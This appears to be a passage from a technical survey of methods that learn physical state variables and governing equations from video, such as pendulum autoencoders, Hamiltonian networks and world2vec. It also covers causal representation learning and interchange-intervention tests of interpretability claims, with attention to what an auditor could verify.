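Edits in Rayworld often failed because the network had no reason to store a disc's position as a separate quantity. Some researchers avoid this problem by fixing the form of the internal state before training. Their usual test case is a film of a swinging pendulum, whose angle θ obeys a very short equation:

$$\ddot\theta = -\sin\theta$$

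The two dots denote acceleration, and the units of time are chosen to make the coefficient 1.

### An equation inside an autoencoder

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, used an autoencoder. Its encoder φ compresses each frame *x* into a few numbers *z*, and its decoder ψ redraws the frame from them. They also required these numbers to obey a sparse equation:

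$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Theta(z)\,\Xi$$

Θ(*z*) is a library of candidate terms, such as 1, *z*, *z*² and sin *z*, and Ξ holds their coefficients, most of which should end up as zero. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

| Loss term | What it enforces |
|---|---|
| ‖x − ψ(z)‖² | The latent numbers contain enough to redraw the frame |
| ‖∇φ(x)ẋ − Θ(z)Ξ‖² | The equation predicts how fast the latent numbers change |
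| ‖ẋ − ∇ψ(z)Θ(z)Ξ‖² | The equation, passed through the decoder, predicts how fast the pixels change |
| ‖Ξ‖₁ | The equation has few terms |

The third term is needed because the encoder can reduce the second just by shrinking *z*. If it makes every latent number 100 times smaller and the decoder scales them up again, the squared error in the second term can fall by a factor of 10,000 even if the equation is no better. The third term compares pixels, which the encoder can't shrink. During training, the program also periodically deletes every term in the equation whose coefficient is below 0.1.

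Their pendulum film was synthetic, and each 51-by-51-pixel frame showed a blurred spot at the pendulum's centre of mass. They used a version of the equation that predicts acceleration, limited the network to a single latent number, and included the sine function in the library. Of ten training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, five recovered the pendulum equation, one found a linear oscillator, in which acceleration is proportional to the angle itself, and four found two-term equations that fitted worse. The best run left unexplained 0.08% of the variation in the pixels and 2% of the variation in the latent acceleration.

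This shows that an equation can be learned from pixels, but the researchers helped considerably by choosing the number of variables, including the right function, and using almost noise-free data. Noise is a serious problem because the method needs rates of change. If readings of the angle, taken 50 times a second, are wrong by up to 0.01 radians, an acceleration calculated from three successive readings could be wrong by up to 0.04/0.02² = 100 radians per second squared, far more than the real acceleration. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) addresses this with a Bayesian version of the method, and *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a denoising component to the training.

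### Energy as the built-in rule

A Hamiltonian network needs no library of terms. It builds in a general law of mechanics, that a system without friction conserves its energy. The network receives a position *q* and a momentum *p* and outputs one number, *H*, which plays the part of the energy. The slopes of *H* then determine the motion:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

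For the pendulum, the right answer is *H* = *p*²/2 + 1 − cos *q*. The two equations then give d*q*/d*t* = *p* and d*p*/d*t* = −sin *q*, which together are the pendulum equation again. Whatever function the network learns, *H* stays constant along the motion, because

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

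In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) trained such networks mostly on measured positions and momenta, by comparing the two slopes with the observed rates of change. They also trained one on simulated video of a pendulum that stayed within 30 degrees of the vertical. An autoencoder turned each pair of successive 28 by 28 frames into two latent numbers, and an extra loss term made one of them track the change in the other. An ordinary network's predicted pendulum soon lost energy, while the Hamiltonian network's stayed close to the true motion for hundreds of frames. *Hamiltonian Generative Networks* (2019) objects that the assumption behind the extra loss term suits a simple pendulum but doesn't hold in general. In a double pendulum, for instance, the momentum paired with one arm's angle depends on how fast both arms move.

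*A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) compares a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one. After about 16 pendulum swings, the Hamiltonian network had drifted 42 times less in energy, and its trajectory error was 15.8 times smaller. Both networks received the pendulum's state directly, so the comparison shows how much conserving energy helps when the state doesn't have to be extracted from video.

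The same law excludes much of what an auditor cares about. When Greydanus and colleagues used readings from a real pendulum, their network roughly conserved energy although the pendulum was slowly losing it to friction, which they call a fundamental limitation. Changing the coordinates wouldn't help, because Hamiltonian motion preserves the area that a group of starting states covers on a plot of *q* against *p*, while friction shrinks it towards a single point at rest. Contact is also difficult to model because a ball's momentum changes almost instantly when it hits a wall, and a smooth *H* can only approximate that with a very steep slope. Most real collisions also lose energy. A Hamiltonian network would be a poor choice for the braking car, since brakes work by friction.

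### Counting the variables first

Champion and colleagues gave their network one latent number and Greydanus and colleagues gave theirs two, because they already knew the answer. Chen and colleagues instead estimated the number from the film, by measuring how the activations of a video predictor are spaced, and only then trained a second network with that many variables. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, later repeated the estimates as part of a method that builds on the same two steps:

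| Filmed system | True number | Chen and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.10 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 4.39 |

Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own faculty, reports the figures that Chen and colleagues got for the single and double pendulums. The researchers considered 4.7 close enough to the double pendulum's four variables, but someone who did not know the answer would have rounded it to five. Huang and colleagues got 2.52 for a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder and rounded it to three. Three agrees with earlier mathematical work, but an estimate so close to the midpoint between two and three is little help by itself. For a film of flames, the program of Chen and colleagues returned 24 variables, and nobody knows the right number.

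The variables were hard to interpret. Two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the other two did not closely match any of the velocities, energies or combinations the team tried. Each time the team restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables but a different set. Kramer notes in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published alongside the paper, that the variables have no units and that an expert must still give them a meaning.

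### A real double pendulum

The double pendulum was a real one. Researchers filmed it against a laboratory wall with an iPhone, and Huang and colleagues used 100 of these clips, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. To make the variables easier to use, they added a penalty for sudden jumps and another that stopped all the states from collapsing into a small region. They then trained a further network *F* to give the rate at which the variables *V* change:

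$$\frac{dV}{dt} = F(V)$$

*F* is a neural network with no readable formula, but one can still do calculus with it. Huang and colleagues searched for states where *F*(*V*) = 0, meaning that nothing moves, and the decoder drew the stable one as a pendulum hanging straight down. From the slopes of *F* around that state they calculated how fast the pendulum oscillates when someone nudges it slightly. The results, in radians per second, were:

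| Oscillation | Expected | Estimated (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 5.43 | 5.16 ± 0.29 |
| Double pendulum, slow | 6.40 | 6.88 ± 0.87 |
| Double pendulum, fast | 14.01 | 16.15 ± 2.30 |

The errors are 5%, 7% and 15%. The expected values for the double pendulum are approximate because they are calculated for frictionless motion and uniform rectangular arms.

These frequencies are useful to an auditor because they don't depend on what the variables mean. If *V* is any smooth, invertible function of the true angles and velocities, the slopes at rest form a matrix *J_V* = *RJR*⁻¹, where *J* is the corresponding matrix for the true variables and *R* describes the change of coordinates. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, and so the same frequencies. An auditor could therefore check the network's dynamics by timing the real system's oscillations, even before anyone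 had worked out what the network's four numbers represent.

### world2vec

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, combine several of these ideas and add control. The network has to predict how a scene responds to actions, such as the torque of a motor. Its encoder *h* turns the last three frames *X_n* into a latent state, usually of 32 numbers. A second network *f* gives the state's rate of change under an action *a*, and the model repeatedly takes a small step in that direction:

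$$\hat z_{n,0} = h(X_n), \qquad \hat z_{n,j+1} = \hat z_{n,j} + \Delta t\, f(\hat z_{n,j}, a_{n+j})$$

Training compares the predicted states with the encodings of the frames that actually followed, up to *K* steps ahead:

$$\min_{h,f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\,\lVert h(X_{n+j}) - \hat z_{n,j}\rVert^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(h,f)$$

The weights *w_j* set the importance of each step. Without the term *R*, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same code. One version of world2vec prevents this by contrasting the correct future with encodings of other moments, and another by pushing the encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution. The network does not reconstruct frames or receive rewards.

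To control a pendulum, the experimenters show the model frames of it standing upright. A planner then tries many sequences of actions inside the model and prefers those whose predicted states come closest to the encoding of the goal. The other two tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. All frames came from a simulator, at 64 by 64 pixels. The next table compares the contrastive version with three other world models:

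| Model | Parameters | Prediction after 1 second (R²) | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 18 million | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec | 0.3 million | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

world2vec has 263,000 parameters, about 19 times fewer than TD-MPC2 and 65 times fewer than DreamerV3. It solved two of the three tasks and failed on CartPole. When the experimenters replaced the CartPole frames with 50 scrambled numbers calculated from its positions and angles, the reward rose to between 700 and 850 out of a maximum of 1,000, so the difficulty seems to be mostly in reading the pixels.

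The comparison is imperfect because the models differed in their training and inputs. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from rewards while practising the tasks, whereas world2vec learned from recordings of random actions. But world2vec also received pictures of the goal, and for Reacher the experimenters made this picture by calculating a suitable arm posture and rendering it. The low prediction scores of the reward-trained models still support the paper's claim that a model can control an environment well without representing its dynamics faithfully.

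Retraining from scratch also changes the learned state less than it did for Chen and colleagues. States from separate runs of world2vec matched with an R² of 95.5% after the best affine change of coordinates, which can only scale, mix and shift the variables. But LeWM scored 99.5% on the same measure and could not predict at all, so agreement between runs is no evidence that a model has learned the dynamics correctly.

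### Predictions that agree with the encoder

The prediction score in the table has a weakness for auditing, because it compares the predicted state with the network's own encoding of the later frames. Results from the other version of world2vec, the one with the bell-shaped spread, show why this matters:

| Task | Steps predicted in training | Physical state decodable by a probe (R²) | Prediction after 1 second (R²) |
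|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | 98.3% | 59.3% |
| Pendulum | 20 | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| CartPole | 1 | 38.4% | 0.0% |
| CartPole | 40 | 38.9% | 88.9% |

On the pendulum, a probe could read the state equally well from both networks, but only the one trained on longer predictions could predict future states accurately. On CartPole, the network trained on 40 steps predicted its own future encodings well, but a nonlinear probe could recover little of the physical state from them. The encoder had probably lost much of the cart's or pole's motion, and what remained was easy to predict. Schmidt and colleagues guard against this with a harder test, in which the model must pick out the correct future among 512 alternatives; the CartPole network was right 37.0% of the time. A comparison with the cart's measured position and speed would expose the problem more directly.

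### Seventy-one attractors and the word "mechanistic"

In the control experiments, *f* was an ordinary network with 42,000 parameters and no readable equation. To obtain equations, Schmidt and colleagues replaced it with a sparse sum of polynomial terms, following Champion and colleagues, and tested it on 71 chaotic systems from an existing database. The inputs were sets of 50 numbers rather than pictures. A random network produced them by scrambling each system's few state variables, and world2vec had to unscramble them and find the dynamics.

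Random disturbances to the motion improved the results. Without them, the learned variables matched the true ones with a median R² of about 0.7 after the best affine change of coordinates. With the strongest disturbances, this rose to about 0.97. The disturbances change the motion itself, so the training data cover directions that an undisturbed system would never visit. Measurement noise, which ruins the method of Champion and colleagues, only obscures those directions. The polynomials, which are readable, were about as accurate as an ordinary network used in their place.

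The paper gives the recovered equation for one system, SprottA. The researchers chose it because its coefficients varied least between runs among the ten systems that the model predicted best. They used the true state variables to convert the learned equation into familiar coordinates, and dropped coefficients below 0.1. This is a fair way to check a method on a known system, but nobody would have the true variables needed to convert the equation for an unknown one.

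"Mechanistic" also means something different here than in mechanistic interpretability. Schmidt and colleagues call a world model mechanistic if it recovers the physical state, models its evolution faithfully and, ideally, provides readable governing equations. The mechanism is the environment's. A circuit analysis would explain how the network gets from pixels to a state, but world2vec leaves that step unexplained. The encoder, which performs it, contains 221,000 of the network's 263,000 parameters.

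### What has come from pixels

The filmed examples are easier to compare side by side:

| Work | Film | Moving system | Noise | Equation recovered | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion and colleagues | Synthetic, 51×51 | One pendulum | None | Yes, in 5 of 10 runs | 2% of latent acceleration unexplained |
| Greydanus and colleagues | Simulated, 28×28 | One pendulum, small swings | None | No, a learned energy function | Close to the truth for hundreds of frames |
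| Huang and colleagues | Real camera, 128×128 | One double pendulum | Camera noise and friction | No, a learned rate of change | Frequencies off by 7% and 15% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Simulated, 64×64 | One pendulum with a motor | None | No, a learned rate of change | 6% of the latent state unexplained after 1 second |

The errors measure different things, so they can't be ranked. But only one of these networks produced a short equation from video, and its video was clean and synthetic, with one moving spot. The only network that learned from real camera footage produced no equation. The 2026 results improve prediction, control and agreement between runs, but world2vec's equations came from scrambled measurements, not from the images it used for control.

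### Is a short equation an explanation?

Suppose that a network has learned a latent number *u* and a correct equation for it. The number may be the angle, or it may be some invertible function of the angle, in which case the equation looks different:

| What the latent number is | Its equation |
|---|---|
| u = θ | ü = −sin u |
| u = −θ | ü = −sin u |
| u = 2θ | ü = −2 sin(u/2) |
| u = e^θ | ü = u̇²/u − u sin(ln u) |

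All four are correct descriptions of the same pendulum. A sparsity penalty rules out the last, and a library that contains sin *u* but not sin(*u*/2) rules out the third. So if training produces ü = −sin *u*, that is evidence that *u* is the angle, with left and right possibly swapped. But this evidence depends on the library, which the researchers wrote knowing how a pendulum moves.

For small swings the equation says much less. The sine of a small angle is nearly the angle itself, so the pendulum behaves almost like a linear oscillator, ü = −*u*, and every multiple of θ obeys that equation. Even position and momentum become interchangeable. If a Hamiltonian network stores *Q* = *p* and *P* = −*q*, then

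$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = P, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = -Q, \qquad H = \tfrac12\,(P^2 + Q^2)$$

which has exactly the same form as before. The number labelled "position" would be the momentum, and the energy would still be conserved. The film used by Greydanus and colleagues stayed within 30 degrees, where the angle and its sine differ by less than 5%, so the equations alone would hardly have distinguished the two.

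Different equations can also fit the same data. In another test, Champion and colleagues trained ten networks on a simulated chemical spiral wave. Three produced equations for a linear oscillation and six for a nonlinear one, and both kinds predicted the test data about equally well. In a third system, whose true equations have seven terms, the seven-term model they chose to present was closer to the truth than a ten-term model but had a higher prediction error.

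An error in the encoder is more dangerous because a correct equation can make the wrong prediction look plausible. The encoder of Champion and colleagues has about 343,000 weights, based on the layer sizes they report, and it feeds an equation with a single coefficient. Suppose someone holds a pendulum still at 60°, but a shadow makes such an encoder read 50°. After release, the pendulum's speed at the bottom should be 2 sin(60°/2) = 1, but the model predicts 2 sin(50°/2) = 0.85. The predicted pendulum is 15% too slow there, but its swing obeys the right law, conserves energy and looks natural in every frame, so an auditor who checked only the equation would find nothing wrong.

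An auditor would therefore have to compare the latent number with protractor measurements under different lighting, backgrounds and camera angles. An autoencoder with a single latent number is easier to edit, however, because the decoder draws the frame from that number alone. Changing the number must change the picture, and there are no earlier frames from which the network could undo the edit.

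### The price in generality

These networks are readable partly because the world they model is so small. Schmidt and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, and they list training across several environments as future work. WAN-1.3B is the smallest of the three large video generators from which probes could read physical information. It has about 5,000 times as many parameters as world2vec and accepts prompts for scenes of almost any kind, and nobody has written down a compact state for it.

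A fixed set of state variables also assumes a fixed set of objects. One pendulum needs two variables and two separate pendulums need four, so a network built for one pendulum has no variables for a second. On a street, the set of objects changes as cars and pedestrians enter and leave. Huang and colleagues also cite studies in which built-in physics made predictions of complex systems worse.

The equation may transfer to a new film better than the encoder does. Champion and colleagues suggest that once the terms are known, one could keep them fixed and train a new encoder, which is much easier than discovering both together. For an auditor, this would work best on a machine with a few known moving parts and a fixed camera, such as an industrial arm. The readable network would also have to be the one that controls the arm.

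## What does causal structure add, and when can the true variables be recovered?

An autoencoder with a built-in equation might store a pendulum's angle or some other function of it. A variable is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, except for ambiguities we can list, such as its units.

Causal ideas help researchers learn variables from video and test explanations of a network. To learn variables, researchers can use recordings in which someone changed one factor and left the others alone, which rules out many wrong variables. To test an explanation, they can change something inside the network and check whether the effects match the explanation's predictions.

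### Why pictures alone do not determine the variables

Suppose that each picture in a large collection shows a ball on a rail. Only the ball's position *x* and the brightness *b* of the floor vary. They vary independently, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their joint density is

$$p(x,b) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(x^2+b^2)/2}$$

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

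$$u = \frac{x+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad w = \frac{x-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Since *u*² + *w*² = *x*² + *b*², the new variables are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A decoder can draw every picture from *u* and *w* by first converting them back to *x* and *b*. The two descriptions therefore produce the same collection of pictures, so more pictures would not help to choose between them. But an auditor who mistook *u* for the ball's position would report that the ball had moved whenever someone turned up the lights.

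Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is not limited to bell curves. Take any two or more independent variables *z* with a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible functions *f* that leave the distribution unchanged although every output depends on every input:

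$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. A method that receives only the pictures can't tell whether it has found *z* or *f*(*z*). To do better, it needs assumptions that favour some variables over others, and the assumptions have to be true of the data.

The theorem leaves open whether existing methods happen to make good assumptions. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training 12,600 models, using six methods at six settings each, with 50 random seeds, on seven image datasets. The seed and the setting mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. The methods were meant to work without such labels, though an auditor can use them if they are available.

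### What time and interventions add

Video can break the tie. Suppose that the pictures are now successive frames, and that the ball's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its position in the next frame, while the floor's brightness has a correlation of only 0.5. Neither influences the other. For the rotated variables,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_t, w_{t+1}) = \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{2} = 0.2$$

*u* helps to predict the next value of *w*, whereas *x* and *b* never help to predict each other. A method that looks for variables that evolve separately can therefore reject *u* and *w*. If both correlations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero and information about change over time would no longer help the method reject them.

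An intervention would still help in that case. When someone dims the lights without touching the ball, *b* changes and *x* doesn't, but both *u* and *w* change. A method given the information that only one factor changed can reject the rotated pair, even without knowing the new light level.

Causal representation learning uses information of this kind to recover causal variables, and often the links between them, from images and other raw data. Its methods typically recover the variables up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each. An auditor could resolve both ambiguities with a few measurements of the real scene.

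Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, applied the idea to image sequences. Their program receives pairs of successive frames and a list *I* of zeros and ones that records which factors someone changed in between, but not the new values. A robot's log of its own actions could supply such a list. An encoder turns each frame into latent numbers *z*, and the program learns to assign each number to one of *K* causal factors or to a leftover group. It predicts the next frame's latent numbers group by group:

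$$p(z^{t+1} \mid z^t, I^{t+1}) = \prod_{i=0}^{K} p\big(z_{\psi_i}^{t+1} \mid z^t, I_i^{t+1}\big)$$

ψ_i is the set of latent numbers assigned to factor *i*, and group 0 holds the remaining numbers, which have no entry in the list. Each group's prediction can use the whole previous frame but only that group's entry in the list. If the position group also encoded brightness, it would change whenever someone adjusted the lights, and the information available for its prediction wouldn't account for the change. Training therefore moves brightness out of the position group. Lippe and colleagues report that the program separated the factors with high accuracy on rendered video.

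The proof behind the method requires that each frame determine all the factors, that the same rules apply throughout, and that the next frame depend only on the current one. It also requires that, for any two factors, the data include interventions on exactly one of them, as stated in the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023). Lippe and colleagues prove that two factors may be impossible to separate if people have only ever changed them together, or never changed either.

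Even then, the program can identify only what the interventions affect. Lippe and colleagues illustrate this with a ball that moves around inside one of two boxes. An intervention moves the ball to the same position in the other box. From these data, the program can identify which box the ball is in, but not which causal factor its position within the box belongs to.

Collisions are a different problem for CITRIS, which assumes that no factor affects another within a single time step. At 25 frames a second, a robot could push one ball into another in the 0.04 seconds between frames, and both velocities would have changed by the next frame. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), another survey, notes that CITRIS fails to find the correct causal graph when there are effects within a time step. A successor, iCITRIS, allows these effects but requires interventions that cut a variable off from all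 its usual causes. A push doesn't do that, because the ball's new velocity still depends on its old one.

### Which leftover ambiguities are harmless?

Some methods identify a group of latent numbers, called a block, without determining the individual numbers inside it. For example, one training run might store a ball's position on a table as (*x*, *y*) and another as (*x* + *y*, *x* − *y*). To put the ball at (3, 1), an auditor would write (3, 1) in the first network and (4, 2) in the second. Both edits set the position block to constants, so they have the same meaning.

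Mixing position with velocity is worse. The network from an earlier example stores *z*₁ = *x* + 2*v* and *z*₂ = *x* − *v* for a ball on a line. To set the position to 0 and keep the velocity, an auditor must write *z*₁ = 2*v* and *z*₂ = −*v*. These values depend on the ball's velocity, so the auditor can't use fixed constants.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that a change of coordinates preserves every causal account built on a set of blocks if and only if it consists of invertible changes within the blocks followed by a reordering of the coordinates. The auditor must keep track of where the reordering moves each block. Any other change breaks at least one account, although a particular account may survive it. In a small synthetic experiment, they transferred edits between independently trained autoencoders, and the effects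 stayed approximately the same.

The close agreement between separate runs of world2vec offers only limited reassurance, because the change of coordinates used to compare them can mix position with velocity. Editing one latent number could therefore correspond to different physical changes in each run.

### A tunnel with five known causes

Researchers usually test these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a harder but still very simple test, using a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters. The lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the two filters control what the camera records. The experimenters set all five inputs, so they knew their true values. An ordinary network trained with labels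 could recover the inputs from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

They then tried one method from each of three families. A method that compares environments received 60,000 images, 10,000 from each environment. Its score is the average correlation between the learned variables and the true ones:

| Images | Correlation with the true inputs (1 = perfect) | Errors in the causal graph |
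|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated, without noise | 0.891 | 2.0 |

The inputs were the same in both cases, so the researchers attribute the collapse to noise from the flickering lamp and the camera sensor, which the method assumes is absent. The second method, which combined images with sensor readings, failed to separate the two filter angles even when one sensor measured an angle almost directly. This method and CITRIS also failed on the simulated data.

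Gamella and colleagues point out that a method that passes their test could still fail elsewhere, so only failure is informative. The test is also weak evidence about the causal links between variables, because the experimenters chose those links. One method's result can't represent its whole family of methods. Still, a street scene has many more causes than this tunnel, and nobody can set them one at a time. For an auditor, the proofs are most useful as a list of conditions to arrange before recording.

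### Swapping speeds in a collision

Causal abstraction starts from a proposed explanation instead of a search for variables. A researcher writes down a short algorithm with named intermediate variables, claims that the network carries out the same computation, and matches each variable *v* to a set of activations *h_v*. If the claim is right, the algorithm and the network must always give the same output as each other when the researcher changes *v* in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change to *h_v* in the network.

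The usual test is an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base *x_b* and a source *x_s*. The experimenter runs the network on the source, records *h_v*, and then runs it on the base with the recorded activations swapped in. The algorithm undergoes the same swap:

$$N\big(x_b;\ h_v \leftarrow h_v(x_s)\big) = A\big(x_b;\ v \leftarrow v(x_s)\big)$$

where *N* is the network's output and *A* the algorithm's. Mechanically this is activation patching, but the algorithm predicts the exact result.

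Suppose that a network watches a ball roll towards a resting ball of 1 kg and predicts how fast the struck ball will leave. If the collision loses no energy and the moving ball has mass *m* and speed *v*, the answer is

$$v' = \frac{2mv}{m+1}$$

In the base clip, a 3 kg ball arrives at 2 m/s, so the struck ball leaves at 3 m/s. In the source clip, a 1 kg ball arrives at 4 m/s, and the struck ball leaves at 4 m/s. The researcher claims that certain activations hold the moving ball's speed and swaps them from the source into the base. The output then depends on what the activations really hold:

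| What the swapped activations hold | Predicted speed of the struck ball |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the output depends on | 3 m/s |
| Everything about the source clip | 4 m/s |
| The moving ball's speed | 2 × 3 × 4 / 4 = 6 m/s |
| The moving ball's momentum, *mv* | 2 × 4 / 4 = 2 m/s |

Only the speed hypothesis predicts 6 m/s, which is not the correct answer for either clip. A probe might decode speed and momentum equally well, so it could not distinguish the hypotheses as clearly. The experimenter repeats the swap with many pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of outputs that match the hypothesis's prediction.

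In their edits to Othello and Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues wanted to control a network through a simulator's variables, whereas the algorithm in causal abstraction is a hypothesis about how the network itself computes.

### Searching for the directions to swap

The researcher may not know which activations to swap, and single neurons may not work. Suppose that the collision network stores speed and mass in two neurons:

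$$a_1 = v + m, \qquad a_2 = v - m$$

The base clip gives (5, −1) and the source clip gives (5, 3). The first neuron has the same value in both clips, so swapping it leaves the output at 3 m/s. Swapping the second gives (5, 3), the source clip's whole state, and the output becomes 4 m/s. Neither swap gives 6 m/s, although the network does encode speed, along the diagonal (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/√2. Swapping only that component gives (7, 1), which encodes a speed of 4 m/s and a mass of 3 kg, and the network outputs 6 m/s.

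Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find such directions automatically. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it as a gradient-based search over linear subspaces. The method rotates the activations with a matrix *R*, swaps the first *k* coordinates, and rotates back:

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[\,D\,R\,h_s + (I - D)\,R\,h_b\,\big]$$

Here *h_b* and *h_s* are the activations for the base and the source, and *D* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses *k* in advance. Training adjusts *R* to make the network's output after each swap match the algorithm's, and leaves the network's weights fixed.

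This makes the search powerful, but the search also optimises the score that later serves as evidence. The Rayworld editors were not trained this way, so this concern applies less to their successes.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. If speed lay along a curve, a researcher might replace *R* with a more flexible invertible function φ, called an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on φ the test becomes meaningless. Some map then makes any algorithm for a task fit any network, provided that five conditions hold:

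| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list all possible inputs, as with digital pictures |
| No lost information | Different inputs produce different activations in every layer |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output |
| Matching order | The layers can follow the order of the algorithm's steps and have neurons to spare |
| Correct outputs | The network solves the task |

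For example, if every clip leaves a different pattern of activations in the collision network, a flexible enough φ can identify each clip from its pattern, calculate the ball's speed, and put it in the coordinate for swapping. After the swap, the inverse of φ can calculate the answer of 6 m/s and produce activations that make the later layers output it. The map has then done the physics calculation, and it could do the same for an algorithm based on momentum, so passing the test would no longer favour either explanation.

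The conditions may not all hold. For instance, an image network that sets negative values to zero can give two pictures the same activations. But the experiments suggest that the danger arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

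One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, linear maps fit almost perfectly only for the fully trained largest model (410 million parameters), and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. A good test should behave this way, although the researchers admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet shown that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do.

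Searching only for linear representations seems riskier for video. In Rayworld, linear edits of a disc's position failed, but a non-linear map from the simulator's state worked, so a linear search could miss a position that a network uses.

Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues found that their map had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. For the collision network, the experimenter could fit the map on balls of 1 to 3 kg and test it on balls of 5 kg. A map that had found the network's speed variable should still work, but one that had only memorised clips would probably fail. This is the more convincing reply because it doesn't require guessing how the network stores information.

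### Parasite features

Even a linear map can make a variable appear to control an output that it does not affect. Suppose that one neuron is +1 for red balls and −1 for blue balls, and that no later layer uses it. A second neuron holds the predicted speed relative to the average. A blue ball at average speed gives (−1, 0) and a red one gives (1, 0). If an experimenter replaces the blue clip's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the red clip's, the result is (0, 1), and the network predicts a faster ball. Colour then appears to control the predicted speed, but repainting the ball in the clip would not change the predicted speed.

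In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a parasite feature, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine the two whenever both directions exist and the inputs form tight, well-separated groups. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

Parasite features were found in trained language models by letting the map rotate the activations and then apply a linear change to just two coordinates. In one model, swapping the gender of a sentence's subject changed the verb from singular to plural, as if English used "is" for men and "are" for women.

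Their second example is more worrying because the false explanation is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had included the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B has an internal variable for this. Using the map, the researchers found a two-dimensional subspace that controlled the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed the subspace, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and about the same after removing random subspaces.

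They acknowledge that the removal is not conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated. But the geometry supports their reading. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, whereas for real subject-verb agreement the two directions could be lined up perfectly.

### What an auditor could check

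Many of the assumptions behind both uses of causality are open to testing, but each test leaves something to trust:

| Assumption | Possible check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each intervention changed only the listed factors | Stage the recordings and measure the other factors | Footage and action logs from the developer |
| The frames show every factor | Train a predictor on recordings with measured values | Factors that nobody measured |
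| No factor affects another between frames | Film at a higher frame rate | Effects faster than the camera |
| The alignment holds beyond the search data | Test on new masses, speeds and backgrounds | Conditions that nobody tried |
| The network does the computing, not the map | Repeat the search on an untrained copy | How much flexibility to allow |
| The network normally uses the swapped directions | Remove them, and compare swaps with real changes to the clip | Whether backup parts hid the effect |

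The condition in the second row can fail for ordinary variables such as mass. A steel ball and a hollow one may look identical, so no method could recover their masses from frames taken before the collision. The invertibility that CITRIS requires would not hold for this scene, however large the dataset.

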